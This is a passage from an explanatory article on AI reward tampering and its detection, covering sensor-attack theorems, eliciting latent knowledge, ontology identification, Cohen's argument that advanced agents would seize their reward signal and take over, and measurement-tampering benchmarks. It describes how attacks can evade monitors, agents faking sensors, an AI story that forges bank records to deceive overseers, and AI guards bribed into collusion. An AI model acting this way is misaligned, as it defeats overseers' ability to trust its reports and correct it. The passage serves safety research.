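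For almost all choices of A and C, a system with p sensors can tolerate any number of corrupted sensors below p/2, which is the most possible. Real systems can be exceptions because they often contain exact zeros. For instance, a microphone may never respond to the lamp.

Finding the right state can also take a lot of computation. The best method finds the state that requires the fewest corrupted sensors, but this problem is NP-hard in general, so no fast method for it is known. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also study a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies. For the five meters at one time step, it gives the median reading, 8. But suppose the two corrupted meters are three times as sensitive as the others, so a brightness of 8 should make them read 24, and the attacker sets both to 18. A brightness of 8 then leaves a total discrepancy of 2 × 6 = 12, while 6 leaves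 only 3 × 2 = 6. The faster method therefore gives 6, while the slower one still gives the correct answer, 8.

Later work extends the result beyond linear systems. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves that the same condition is necessary and sufficient for differentially flat nonlinear systems. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) gives a sufficient condition for other nonlinear systems, which again requires more than twice as many sensors as the attacker corrupts. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) covers an attacker who can also alter r of the system's inputs. The designer must then be able to recover the state after removing any 2s sensors, without knowing the values of any 2r inputs.

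*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) offers methods with weaker requirements. One method needs the state to remain observable after the removal of only s sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada's condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so this method can't work against every possible attack. A designer would need a reason to think that the agent won't find the attacks it doesn't cover.

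### Tampering that no monitor can detect

Sometimes it would be enough to know that tampering has occurred, even without recovering the state. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, show exactly when this is impossible. Let y(x, u, t) be the readings at time t if the system starts in state x and the attacker applies u, which may alter both the system and its sensors. The attack is undetectable if and only if, for some states x₁ and x₂,

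y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t.

An attack is undetectable if the readings it produces match those of an undisturbed system that started in some other state. Suppose a lamp's brightness halves at each step, from 8 to 4 to 2. If all five meters show 6, 3 and 1.5, the attack is undetectable, because a lamp that started at 6 would give the same readings. If all five show 6 at every step, a monitor that models how the lamp fades detects the attack, but comparing the meters at a single moment doesn't reveal it because they all agree.

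Detecting tampering requires fewer intact sensors than identifying which sensors were corrupted. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls k variables can hide which ones are under attack if and only if some attack on at most 2k variables is undetectable. For the fading lamp, the smallest undetectable attack involves all five meters. A monitor can therefore detect tampering with up to four of them, since at least one intact meter will give a different reading. It is guaranteed to identify the corrupted meters only if there are no more than two.

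A designer might try to catch the attacker with a secret test. Suppose the designer adds 1 to the lamp's brightness at the second step, so the true values are 8, 5 and 2.5. If the meters replay a recording of 6, 3 and 1.5, they don't respond to the test and the monitor detects the attack. But an attacker who subtracts 2, 1 and 0.5 from the true readings produces 6, 4 and 2, exactly what a lamp that started at 6 would produce under the same test. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that in linear systems a test signal never removes the possibility of an undetectable attack, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal. Tests are still useful against cruder tampering. For example, briefly switching the real lamp on and off would expose a photograph because, like a recording, it wouldn't respond.

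### Learned models and sensors within reach

These theorems assume that the designer knows how the system behaves and how each sensor responds to it. A learned model has to learn this from data, which weakens the guarantees in several ways.

If the agent has been tampering throughout training, the model may learn the tampered readings as normal. A filter that always removes a quarter of the light is harmless, because the model learns a different scale for that meter. A meter that has shown a recording from the start is a more serious problem, because the training data contain no examples of how that meter responds to the lamp.

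Training only on clean data causes a different problem. If all five meters always agree during training, a model can predict them from any one, and it has no examples from which to learn what a disagreement means. It might average the readings, and then two corrupted meters showing 6 would lower its estimate from 8 to 7.2. The rule that at most two meters are corrupted has to come from the designer or from examples of tampering, such as those used to train detectors that take several measurements as input.

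Even a good learned model makes small errors. If its predictions are normally off by up to 5 percent, a monitor has to accept discrepancies of that size, so the agent can shift the readings by the same amount unnoticed. Pasqualetti and colleagues similarly point out that noise can hide an attack whose signal resembles the noise.

The limit on the number of corrupted sensors matters more than any of this. Once the agent can reach all the sensors, the theorems give no protection, and adding more sensors within its reach doesn't help. Counting devices can also be misleading, because one attack can corrupt several of them. Fawzi and colleagues point out that an apparent attack on a sensor may be an attack on its communication link. If five meters send their readings through one cable, an agent that controls the cable controls all five readings. Similarly, one large photograph can block the view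 of five cameras. A designer who relies on these results has to keep more than half of the sensors out of the agent's reach, assuming that each sensor would be enough by itself.

### What several views have in common

Extra sensors can also help a model learn the right latent variables. Cheng and colleagues list content shared across views as one of several kinds of side information that can single out some of these variables. They cite a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues on multi-view causal representation learning, where each sensor registers only some of the latent variables. In that setting, a learner can recover the shared variables as a block, up to an invertible transformation.

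Suppose two cameras film the lamp, each through its own tinted filter. The learner trains one encoder per camera so that the encoders' outputs agree at every moment while keeping as much information as possible. The first encoder's output can't depend on the first camera's filter, because the second camera doesn't register that filter and its encoder couldn't match the change. Both cameras register the lamp, so the lamp can stay in the shared output. Unlike control alone, this method separates a variable that belongs to one sensor from a variable in the world.

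The argument requires each filter to change sometimes while the lamp and the other filter stay the same. If the agent always moves both filters together, each camera's picture also reveals the state of the other camera's filter, and the shared output may include it. A photograph that covers one lens completely causes a different failure, because that camera no longer has any information about the lamp and its encoder can't match the other one. The two outputs then disagree, which shows that something is wrong but not which camera to trust. A third camera would resolve this if the agent could cover only one of the three.

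Sensors of different kinds are harder to fool with a single action. A camera and a thermometer near the lamp both register whether it is lit, but putting a photograph of the lit lamp in front of the camera doesn't warm the thermometer. The agent would also have to use a heater at the same time. If it did so throughout training, the photograph and heater would make the two readings change together, as the lamp does, and the learner could mistake them for the lamp.

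## Attaching the reward to the right latent variable

Suppose training has gone well, and the model represents the lamp's state separately from what is in front of the camera lens. One latent variable, ℓ, is 1 if the lamp is lit. Another, d, is 1 if a photograph of a lit lamp is hiding a dark one. Each is otherwise 0. The picture is bright when either is 1, so its brightness is ℓ + d. The designer still has to choose how to compute the reward from these variables, and nothing in the model marks ℓ as the one to reward.

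Hibbard's designer chose the variable using a verbal description that fitted only that one. A trained network's latent variables are unlabelled numbers, so designers usually rely on examples instead. A person labels some situations "lit" or "dark", and training adjusts the readout until it reproduces the labels.

### What the labels leave open

| Situation | Lamp readout, ℓ | Picture readout, ℓ + d | Correct label | Label from someone who sees only the picture |
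|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit lamp, clear lens | 1 | 1 | lit | lit |
| Dark lamp, clear lens | 0 | 0 | dark | dark |
| Lit lamp behind the photograph | 1 | 1 | lit | lit |
| Dark lamp behind the photograph | 0 | 1 | dark | lit |

If every label comes from an untampered picture, only the top two rows occur, and both readouts fit all the labels, however many there are. Adding cases with a photograph in front of a lit lamp doesn't separate the readouts either. Only a dark lamp behind the photograph does, and a single correct label for that case rules out the picture readout. But if the person labeling that case mistakes the photograph for the real scene, the wrong label rules out the lamp readout instead.

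The reward can attach to the wrong variable even when most of the labels are right. Suppose the labeller checks ten dark lamps, each hidden behind a photograph of a lit one, and notices the edge of the photograph in seven cases but misses it in three. The lamp readout then differs from three labels, and the picture readout differs from seven. A third readout, which gives 1 for a lit lamp or for a photograph good enough to fool the labeller, matches all ten. Training would select the third readout because it fits the labels best, and an agent rewarded by it would have a reason to make better photographs.

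Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two general results about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their setting, an agent answers questions about a variable that its evaluator can't observe. The evaluator gives a point if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the most probable value according to the agent's own model. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.59 to the lamp being lit, "lit" is the honest answer even if the lamp is dark. An *evaluation simulator* instead answers with whatever the evaluator would believe.

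One theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict. An honest agent loses points on those mistakes and a simulator doesn't, so every agent that earns the most reward under all conditions is a simulator. The other covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Honest agents and simulators then earn the same reward in training, so a training method that selects only on reward may produce either.

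The paper's title overstates the second theorem, which shows only that honesty can't be guaranteed. The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. Real training methods favour some functions over others, and the theorem doesn't show whether they favour the lamp or the labeller.

The same paper gives an example of how good labels can help. A weather agent learns that the wind gauge supplying its reports has jammed and always shows "no wind". If the evaluator checks the agent's answers against a different weather station, a capable agent stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from its other measurements. For the lamp, a person in the room could provide this independent check, but the problem is much harder when nobody can look behind the photograph.

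### The guarded diamond

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examine this harder problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, their 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their example, an AI system controls a vault whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. Its predictor takes recent camera video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake.

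ARC's idea is to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. This is a readout in the sense used here. ARC describes two reporters that training might produce:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into terms people use. The predictor might store what is at every position in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's position and picks the matching description.
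- The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

The two agree whenever a person would judge the situation correctly. If people label only cases they fully understand, the labels can't separate them.

One strategy ARC proposes is to have a person operate the vault, tamper with it on purpose and supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator labels the diamond as gone, but a reporter that simulates the observer says it is still there. An observer who checks three flaws at random would miss the one the operator used 97 percent of the time, so this method could produce plenty of informative labels.

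The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. It matches every label the operator can produce, except where the predictor also misses the tampering, and the direct translator fails in those cases too. But the vault's AI might later corrupt the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about. The thorough person wouldn't suspect anything, so this reporter would answer that the diamond is safe.

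Another strategy is to expand what people know by having AI assistants help them do science, so that the operator could tamper in more advanced ways and still label the results correctly. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that the assistants are safe and honest. In the counterexample, gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains the predictor, may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process that also has to explain it to people. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the system. Within that limit, the predictor may still use facts that the best-informed people don't know, and a reporter that simulates those people would miss tampering that exploits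 those facts.

Both counterexamples are possible, though ARC doesn't claim they are likely. It rejects a strategy as soon as it can describe one plausible case of failure, because it wants methods that keep working for systems far more capable than people. Both strategies fail by that standard. But for a camera with a few dozen known weaknesses, labels from the person who did the tampering would probably be good enough.

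The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give an honourable mention to a proposal that needs no label for the tampered case. The proposal compares two worlds with identical observations. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, so training can reward reporters whose answers differ. For the lamp, this excludes the readout ℓ + d, which is 1 for both the lit lamp and the photograph. But it doesn't exclude ℓ + 2d, which fits every honest label, differs between the two worlds and gives the photograph twice the reward of the lit lamp. A designer would also have to restrict the form of the readout or the direction of the difference.

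### When the model contains no lamp

A detailed model might have variables for the current in the wire, the temperature of the filament and the light at a thousand points in the room, but none for "lit". Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky called the general problem *ontology identification*. The designer has to connect a goal to the agent's world model without knowing what that model will contain.

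Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to specify an agent that, given vast computing power, makes as much diamond as possible. He picked diamond because it has a clear physical definition. According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four others. The example sets aside the vagueness of human values and the limits of real computers, but a difficulty remains.

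Suppose the designer writes the goal in terms of atoms, and the agent later learns nuclear physics and replaces the atoms in its model with protons, neutrons and electrons. The word "carbon" in the goal no longer refers to anything in the model. A physicist could repair the definition by counting nuclei with six protons. But the designer has to write a general repair procedure before knowing what physics the agent will discover, and nobody can list every possibility beforehand.

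ARC runs into the same problem when it considers letting people adopt whichever model predicts best. That model might not represent diamonds or robbers, in which case people using it could label only the observations themselves.

According to John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem*, what people value depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, but when they give labels they can judge only what they are shown. In his example, an AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. A genocide is quietly taking place in one world, but the pictures don't draw attention to it. The person ranks that world about as high as one without the genocide, despite strongly preferring the latter. *The pointers problem distilled* concludes that an AI that relies only on such rankings will optimise people's estimates of their values. In the lamp example, someone who ranks pictures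 will rank the photograph as high as the lit lamp.

A person may also value something that a better model doesn't contain. An eighteenth-century chemist might have wanted air free of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, and no variable in a modern model corresponds to it exactly. Lamps and diamonds seem safer, because physicists still recognised both after changing their theory of matter.

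### Would the intended variable stand out?

Wentworth's *natural abstraction* hypothesis, that different learners who model the same world will arrive at many of the same high-level variables, is a reason for optimism. Children provide some evidence for it. They learn what a word means from a handful of examples, which would be too few to single out one of the many ways of dividing up a scene unless the child already had a short list of likely candidates.

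In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell gave conditions under which one learner's variable must be a function of another's. Suppose a camera and a thermometer both respond to the lamp, and either reading alone determines whether the lamp is lit. Let B be all the latent variables of some other model, and suppose B fully explains why the two readings agree, meaning they are independent given B. Then B determines whether the lamp is lit. If it didn't, the lamp could be either lit or dark for some value of B, and each reading would determine which. The readings would then be correlated given B, which contradicts the assumption.

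So any model that explains why the camera and thermometer agree must represent the lamp in some form, however unfamiliar its other variables are. This partly answers the worry about ontology. But the argument requires the picture alone to determine the state of the lamp, and it doesn't if a photograph might be covering the lens. A version of the argument that allows rare exceptions would treat tampering as an exception, so it wouldn't cover the cases the designer cares about.

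The picture is a natural variable too. Either half of a bright picture is enough to tell that the whole picture is bright, so by the same argument other models will also contain the picture's brightness. Natural abstractions may give the designer a short list of candidates, but both the lamp and the picture will be on it. The list is still very useful because a few labelled cases can narrow it down. If it has a thousand entries, ten correctly labelled cases are enough to find the right one, provided each is chosen to eliminate half of those remaining.

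Designers could also prefer the simplest readout that fits the labels, but which readout is simplest depends on how the model stores its information. One model might store ℓ and d, while another stores b = ℓ + d and d. Each pair can be calculated from the other. In untampered pictures d is always 0, so a linear readout trained on them with the usual penalty on large weights gives d no weight. This readout is ℓ, the lamp, in the first model and b, the picture, in the second. An identifiability theorem that guarantees recovery of the hidden variables only up to an invertible change allows both models.

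A simplicity requirement may work against the intended readout, the direct translator, as models grow. A comment on *implications of automated ontology identification* argues that a strong requirement can rule it out, because it may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor. The length of a human simulator depends mainly on the person it simulates, so it needn't grow with the predictor. A penalty on computation could instead favor the direct translator, which only has to convert what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning from the video. ARC finds it plausible that direct translation is the natural solution, but argues that the penalties it considered don't guarantee it.

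Causal structure can rule out some candidates. The switch sends current through the lamp, the lamp sends light to the lens, the lens forms the picture, and a person labels the picture. As long as everything works, all of these agree, and a readout of any of them fits the labels. A designer who requires the rewarded variable to be a cause of the picture rules out the picture and the label, but not the switch, the current, the lamp or the light at the lens. Choosing the earliest cause would select the switch, and the agent would then be rewarded whenever the switch is closed, even if the bulb is broken.

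Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by Richens and Everitt that gives reason to expect a very capable agent to represent this chain. It shows that an agent able to act well under every change to its environment must have learned how causes and effects are connected there. But the theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so it doesn't help choose one. Recent methods that isolate what each action controls have a similar limit, since the agent can control both the lamp and the photograph. The most promising approach is probably to use causal structure to narrow the list of candidates, then collect correct labels from cases where the candidates differ, such as a broken bulb or a covered lens.

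### The agent's own guess about its reward

An agent that learns what to pursue from its rewards faces the same ambiguity as the designer, and it can run experiments to resolve it. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne base an argument on this in their 2022 paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

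He imagines a box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. Two models explain every reward the agent has received so far. In the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will discard the distal model.

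The argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Experiments that separate the two models cost it little.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it enough power to secure its reward permanently.
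6. It would defeat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it can win.

The first four premises imply that the agent will run the test and then optimize for what the camera records. Cohen adds the last two to conclude that the agent would take over the world if it could, and would direct all available resources to protecting its reward signal, including energy that people need to grow food. The first four premises are enough to conclude that an agent in an unsupervised room with a lamp would start pressing the button.

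The argument applies to agents that must infer from a signal what earns them reward. An agent with a fixed readout doesn't need to make this inference, although the labels that trained the readout came through a similar channel. Cohen also extends the argument to agents that infer people's goals from their actions. Such an agent might conclude that the people's goal was to have human-like actions recorded on its computer, and then take control of the recording. He considers this a little less likely, because the proximal model may seem less plausible from the start.

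How much the agent must stand to gain can be calculated for the lamp. Suppose honest repairs earn 0.8 points per step on average. *Press* earns 1 point under the proximal model and nothing under the distal one, and the agent gives the proximal model a probability of p. If it tries *press* once and then does whatever works best, its expected total over N steps is

p · N + (1 − p) · 0.8 · (N − 1).

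Never trying earns 0.8 · N, so the experiment is worthwhile if N > 4(1 − p)/p. The agent has to care about more than 396 steps if p is 0.01, and roughly four billion if p is one in a billion.

Cohen accepts that the premise about plausibility fails for some agents. The rule that winning earns a point can explain a chess program's rewards. The proximal model involves a planet, a computer and people watching the game, and is so much more complex that testing it would waste moves. An agent that works with cameras and computers needs to model them anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

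A designer might try to rule out the proximal model by covering the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replies that this message also needs a physical channel, such as a button, so the agent can adopt a slightly longer proximal model in which the reward is the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Labels have the same weakness, because a correctly labelled photograph rules out the model "picture bright" but not the model "whatever the labeller enters". Still, Cohen thinks that enough of these complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and he would like others to investigate this.

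Other critics doubt that trained agents aim at reward at all. Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target" argues that training selects behaviour that has earned reward, which need not produce an agent that wants reward. Similarly, *Reward Function Design* points out that actor-critic systems, in which a second network learns to estimate how good a situation is, generally plan using that estimate and not the reward function. If such a system has experienced only real repairs, the estimate may be high for a lit lamp and low for a photograph.

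Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to discover its goal as it goes. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can tamper with that observation. He also finds it hard to believe that an agent could be far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. The interviewers object that evolution selected people for having offspring, yet few people try to have as many as possible. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on what really happens. A learning algorithm with a world model can also train on imagined situations, so it can correct a bad substitute for reward before the difference matters in practice.

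This reply is persuasive for agents that keep receiving reward while they work, but weaker for agents that stop receiving it after training, because they no longer have a signal to investigate. Cohen expects such agents to be less useful in some settings. An agent that keeps learning may also discover tampering by accident, since one press that earns a full point will raise its estimate of the photograph.

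A designer can try to make the remaining premises false. If an agent cares only about its next five rewards, then by the formula above, a single test is worthwhile only if p exceeds 4/9. Cohen agrees that a short horizon helps, but warns that an agent concerned only with the next hour might break the clock that ends the hour. He also proposes sealing the agent in a room with its human operator and ending the agent's episode whenever the door opens. The agent then could not affect the outside world during the period it cares about, but people outside could benefit only from what the operator learned.

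He considers using other AI systems as guards less promising, because the guards would also have an incentive to gain permanent control of their rewards, and a more advanced agent could offer them that control in return for not interfering. This argument assumes that the guards themselves satisfy the first four premises. A guard with a short horizon, or one that only imitates a person, might have no reason to accept the offer.

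Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the premise about rational planning. It considers many models that fit its past observations and judges each plan by the worst result any model predicts. If every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place. In the lamp example, *repair* has an expected value of 0.8 under both models, while the worst case for *press* is 0, so the agent keeps repairing the lamp and never finds out that the photograph would have earned more.

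## What experiments with trained models show

The choice of readout matters only if the model stores the lamp's state separately from the picture. The identifiability theorems concern ideal learners, but researchers have also tested real networks in two ways. Some train encoders on simulated worlds whose hidden state they know, and measure how much of that state the latent variables contain. Others train a network to predict several measurements of one fact, then try to detect false measurements from its activations.

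### Recovering joint angles from pictures

Klindt and colleagues tested their theorem about LeJEPA, the method that pulls the latent variables of neighbouring observations together while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. They scored recovery with R², the share of a variable's variation that a linear formula can predict from other variables. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

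Their simplest worlds have two hidden variables and one of four nonlinear observation maps. One map is a spiral that, like the swirl described earlier, leaves a Gaussian distribution unchanged. The encoder undid the spiral up to a rotation, as the theorem predicts.

Klindt and colleagues then increased the number of hidden variables. R² stayed above 0.999 for up to 2,048 of them. At 4,096 it fell to 0.663, but rose to 0.9994 when the network processed 1,024 examples at a time instead of 256. They matched the encoders' architecture to the observation map so that any failure would come from the training. The results show that training finds the right solution when the network can easily express it, but not whether it would do so with an ordinary camera.

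A harder test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints whose angles form the hidden state. The input to a convolutional network was only rendered images of the arm. In one version, the angles came from a Gaussian distribution and drifted by the rule in the theorem. R² was 0.67 when the correlation between successive angles was 0.3, and reached 0.95 for correlations of 0.9 and above.

In the other version, the pictures came from 10,000 episodes in which a reinforcement-learning agent moved the arm towards goals. The encoder trained on pairs of pictures a fixed number of frames apart.

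| Frames apart | R² for latent variables, predicted from the angles | R² for the first angle, predicted from the latent variables | R² for the second angle, predicted from the latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The theorem predicts a score near 1 in every column, since the latent variables should be a rotation of the angles. The score never exceeds 0.5 in the column that predicts the latent variables from the angles, so at least half of what the encoder represents is not a linear function of the arm's position. Klindt and colleagues treat this as a failure of recovery. The last two columns matter more to a designer who wants a readout. With pictures eight frames apart, a linear readout recovers about 80 percent of the variation in each angle. With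 neighbouring frames, it recovers the first angle moderately well but does not recover the second at all.

One possible reason is that the first joint changes more slowly. At a gap of four frames, its angle has a correlation of 0.997 with its later value, against 0.991 for the second joint. If the angles were Gaussian, the square of the first angle would have a correlation of 0.997², or about 0.994, so it would be more predictable than the second angle. An encoder trained for predictability might then represent the first joint twice and neglect the second, just as it might represent a rarely moved lens cover twice and neglect the lamp. But this can't fully explain the result, because the same comparison holds at a gap of eight frames (0.984 against 0.982), where the encoder recovered both joints best.

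The experiment can't identify the cause, because the agent's trajectories break several assumptions at once. The angles are not Gaussian, the two joints change at different rates, and the angles wrap around at the joint limits. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk. An agent pursuing a goal usually doesn't explore this way, so a world model trained on its ordinary behaviour is likely to be in the worse of the two situations.

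The difference also affected planning. For 30 pairs of starting and goal positions, Klindt and colleagues drew a straight line between the two in latent space and looked up the pictures nearest to it. With the Gaussian encoder, the resulting movements required about as little effort as straight lines between the true joint angles. With the encoder trained on trajectories eight frames apart, they required more. A reward for getting closer to a goal in that latent space would therefore have favoured detours even without camera tampering.

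Designers also have to choose the number of latent variables without knowing how many hidden variables the world has. In a world with eight hidden variables, an encoder with fewer than eight latent variables kept as many independent directions of the hidden state as it had room for and recovered the rest poorly, rather than blending all eight together. Klindt and colleagues leave open which directions survive, so a small encoder might represent the furniture accurately and leave out the lamp. An encoder with more latent variables than it needed spread its variation over fewer directions than it had latent variables. Designers can measure this spread without knowing the true state. If the variation fills every available direction, the encoder may be too small.

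Nobody knows the full hidden state behind natural photographs, so Klindt and colleagues tested whether linear readouts could detect factors that people had annotated in ImageNet pictures. The average accuracy was 0.677 with LeJEPA and 0.589 with DINO, another training method, on the same images. LeJEPA's score is far from the near-perfect recovery in the simulated worlds.

### When the model knows the state but not the button

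Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem covers worlds with actions, tested what happens when an agent's actions follow too closely from the state. Their simulated agent chooses

a = √(1 − σ²) · K s + σ · noise,

where s is the hidden state and K is a fixed matrix. The number σ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the action is independent of the state. The formula keeps the overall spread of the actions the same for every σ, so a model trained with a small σ still sees large and small actions. It just doesn't see many different actions in the same state.

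At σ = 0, the trained model accurately predicted the results of the agent's usual actions but made large errors on unusual ones. As σ rose, these errors shrank, and the model recovered the separate effects of state and action. The result held across four nonlinear observation maps, with five training runs each. Zhang and colleagues used the same test actions throughout, so the experiment supports the predicted trend but not the exact factor of 1/σ² in their theorem.

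The encoder's error stayed low throughout these runs. The model represented the hidden state correctly but mispredicted how an unfamiliar action would change it. In the lamp example, a designer could test an encoder on thousands of pictures, confirm that it distinguishes the lamp from the cover, and still have a model that predicts that *press* will light the lamp.

The errors also affected planning. Zhang and colleagues had a planner choose, from a fixed set of action sequences, the one whose predicted end point was closest to a goal, then ran it in the true world. When the training actions varied little, the chosen sequence could end far from where the model predicted. The average distance from the goal was nearly zero when they varied a lot. This is good evidence that varied actions matter, though it comes from small linear worlds in which the observation always reveals the whole state.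 No action in these worlds, or in the Reacher experiment, alters the sensor.

### Four datasets of false measurements

The benchmark by Roger and colleagues tests something closer to tampering, though it involves no camera or agent. Each case pairs a text with several yes-or-no measurements of whether something is true, and a language model learns to predict the measurements from the text. The researchers then try to turn this model into a detector that tells whether it is actually true.

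| Dataset | Hidden fact | Measurements | Network | Score for predicting whether all measurements are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in the vault after a short program has run | The contents' greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed description | Codegen, 350 million parameters | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.91 |
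| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Positive emotions, predictions and film references in a rewritten version | MPT, 7 billion | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | The results of 5 to 10 tests | Codegen, 2 billion | 0.80 |

Each dataset has two parts. In the *trusted* part, the measurements always agree with the fact. This part contains the easy cases that a person could check, such as simple stories or programs of at most four lines. The *untrusted* part is larger and more varied, and some of its measurements are false. During training, the detector can use the measurements from both parts, but not the true answers for the untrusted part.

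The hard cases are those in which every measurement is positive. In one fake positive from the stories, an AI has to earn $5 billion in two months and instead plans to deceive its overseers by forging the bank's website, sending the auditor a phishing email and inventing transaction records. In a fake positive from the programs, the task is to add two numbers and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The program passes both tests by doubling the first number, which gives the wrong answer whenever the two numbers differ.

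The datasets differ in how well they represent tampering. The tests are too weak to expose the program that doubles its input, but the program doesn't interfere with them, so it isn't tampering by the definition used here. The stories describe deliberate tampering, but the bank accounts in them are fictional. GPT-4 wrote the stories, predicted what the auditor would find, and supplied the "true" answer. Roger and colleagues call the diamond dataset their least realistic, but it is the only one where running code determines both the measurements and the truth.

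They measure a detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen real positive a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For an upper bound, they also train detectors on the true answers, which a designer wouldn't have in practice.

A high AUROC on the diamond dataset doesn't show that anyone has found the variable for the diamond. Roger and colleagues leave out test cases in which the diamond is present but some measurement would have been positive without it. For the lamp, the equivalent case is a lit lamp behind a photograph of a lit lamp. A detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering rank the remaining cases the same way, so they get the same score. Roger and colleagues accept this because either detector could remove the incentive to tamper.

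### Finding the difference without labels

The simplest approach is to train a detector on the trusted cases and hope it works on the untrusted ones. But as described earlier, training on trusted cases can't separate the lamp readout from the picture readout, because the two agree on every trusted case. Roger and colleagues therefore tried methods that also use the untrusted cases. Most of these methods train a *probe*, a linear readout of the network's internal numbers, after the network has learned to predict the measurements.

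**Probing for evidence of tampering** relies on tampering attempts that fool only some of the sensors. If a photograph fools the camera but not the thermometer, the measurements disagree, and the designer knows that something is wrong even without knowing whether the lamp is lit. The probe learns to separate these inconsistent cases from the trusted ones. The hope is that it will also respond to tampering that fools every sensor, because the network represents complete and partial tampering similarly.

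**Dirtiness probing** trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, which include both real and fake ones. It works if the fake positives differ more from the trusted ones in the network's internal representations than the real untrusted positives do.

**Probing after concept erasure** (PACE) removes the information the designer doesn't want the probe to use. It finds the direction from the average internal state for negative cases to the average for positive ones, and deletes that direction from the network's internal states. It then trains a probe on the trusted cases using what is left.

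A small example shows why this might help. Suppose the network stores just two numbers, ℓ for a lit lamp and b for a bright picture. A lit lamp gives (1, 1), a dark lamp gives (0, 0), and a photograph hiding a dark lamp gives (0, 1). If one in five bright pictures is fake, the average for bright pictures is (0.8, 1), while the average for dark pictures is (0, 0). Deleting the direction between the averages leaves a single quantity,

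ℓ − 0.8b.

The value is 0.2 for the lit lamp, 0 for the dark lamp and −0.8 for the photograph. The probe learns from trusted cases that a higher value means a lit lamp, so it ranks the photograph below even the visibly dark lamp.

The example also shows a weakness. If a fraction f of the bright pictures is fake, the lit lamp scores f and the dark lamp still scores 0, so when f is very small the two trusted cases are almost indistinguishable and the probe has little to learn from. This may partly explain why, in the diamond experiments, PACE outperformed the other probes only when fake positives were common relative to real ones.

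**Exclusion fine-tuning** changes how the network is trained instead of adding a probe afterwards. The network predicts each measurement separately and also predicts whether all of them are positive. Training for this overall prediction leaves out untrusted cases in which every measurement is positive. The network can still use signs of tampering to predict the separate measurements, but training does less to link those signs to the overall prediction. If the method works, the overall prediction continues to depend on whether the diamond is present.

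Roger and colleagues found evidence against their own explanation of why exclusion fine-tuning works. On the diamond dataset, the method reached an AUROC of 0.89. When they dropped the extra training on separate measurements and kept only the restricted training of the overall prediction, the score was 0.90. Under their explanation, the extra training should have helped, so the method probably succeeds for some other reason.

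### How close the detectors came

| Dataset | What worked | Compared with training on true answers |
|---|---|---|
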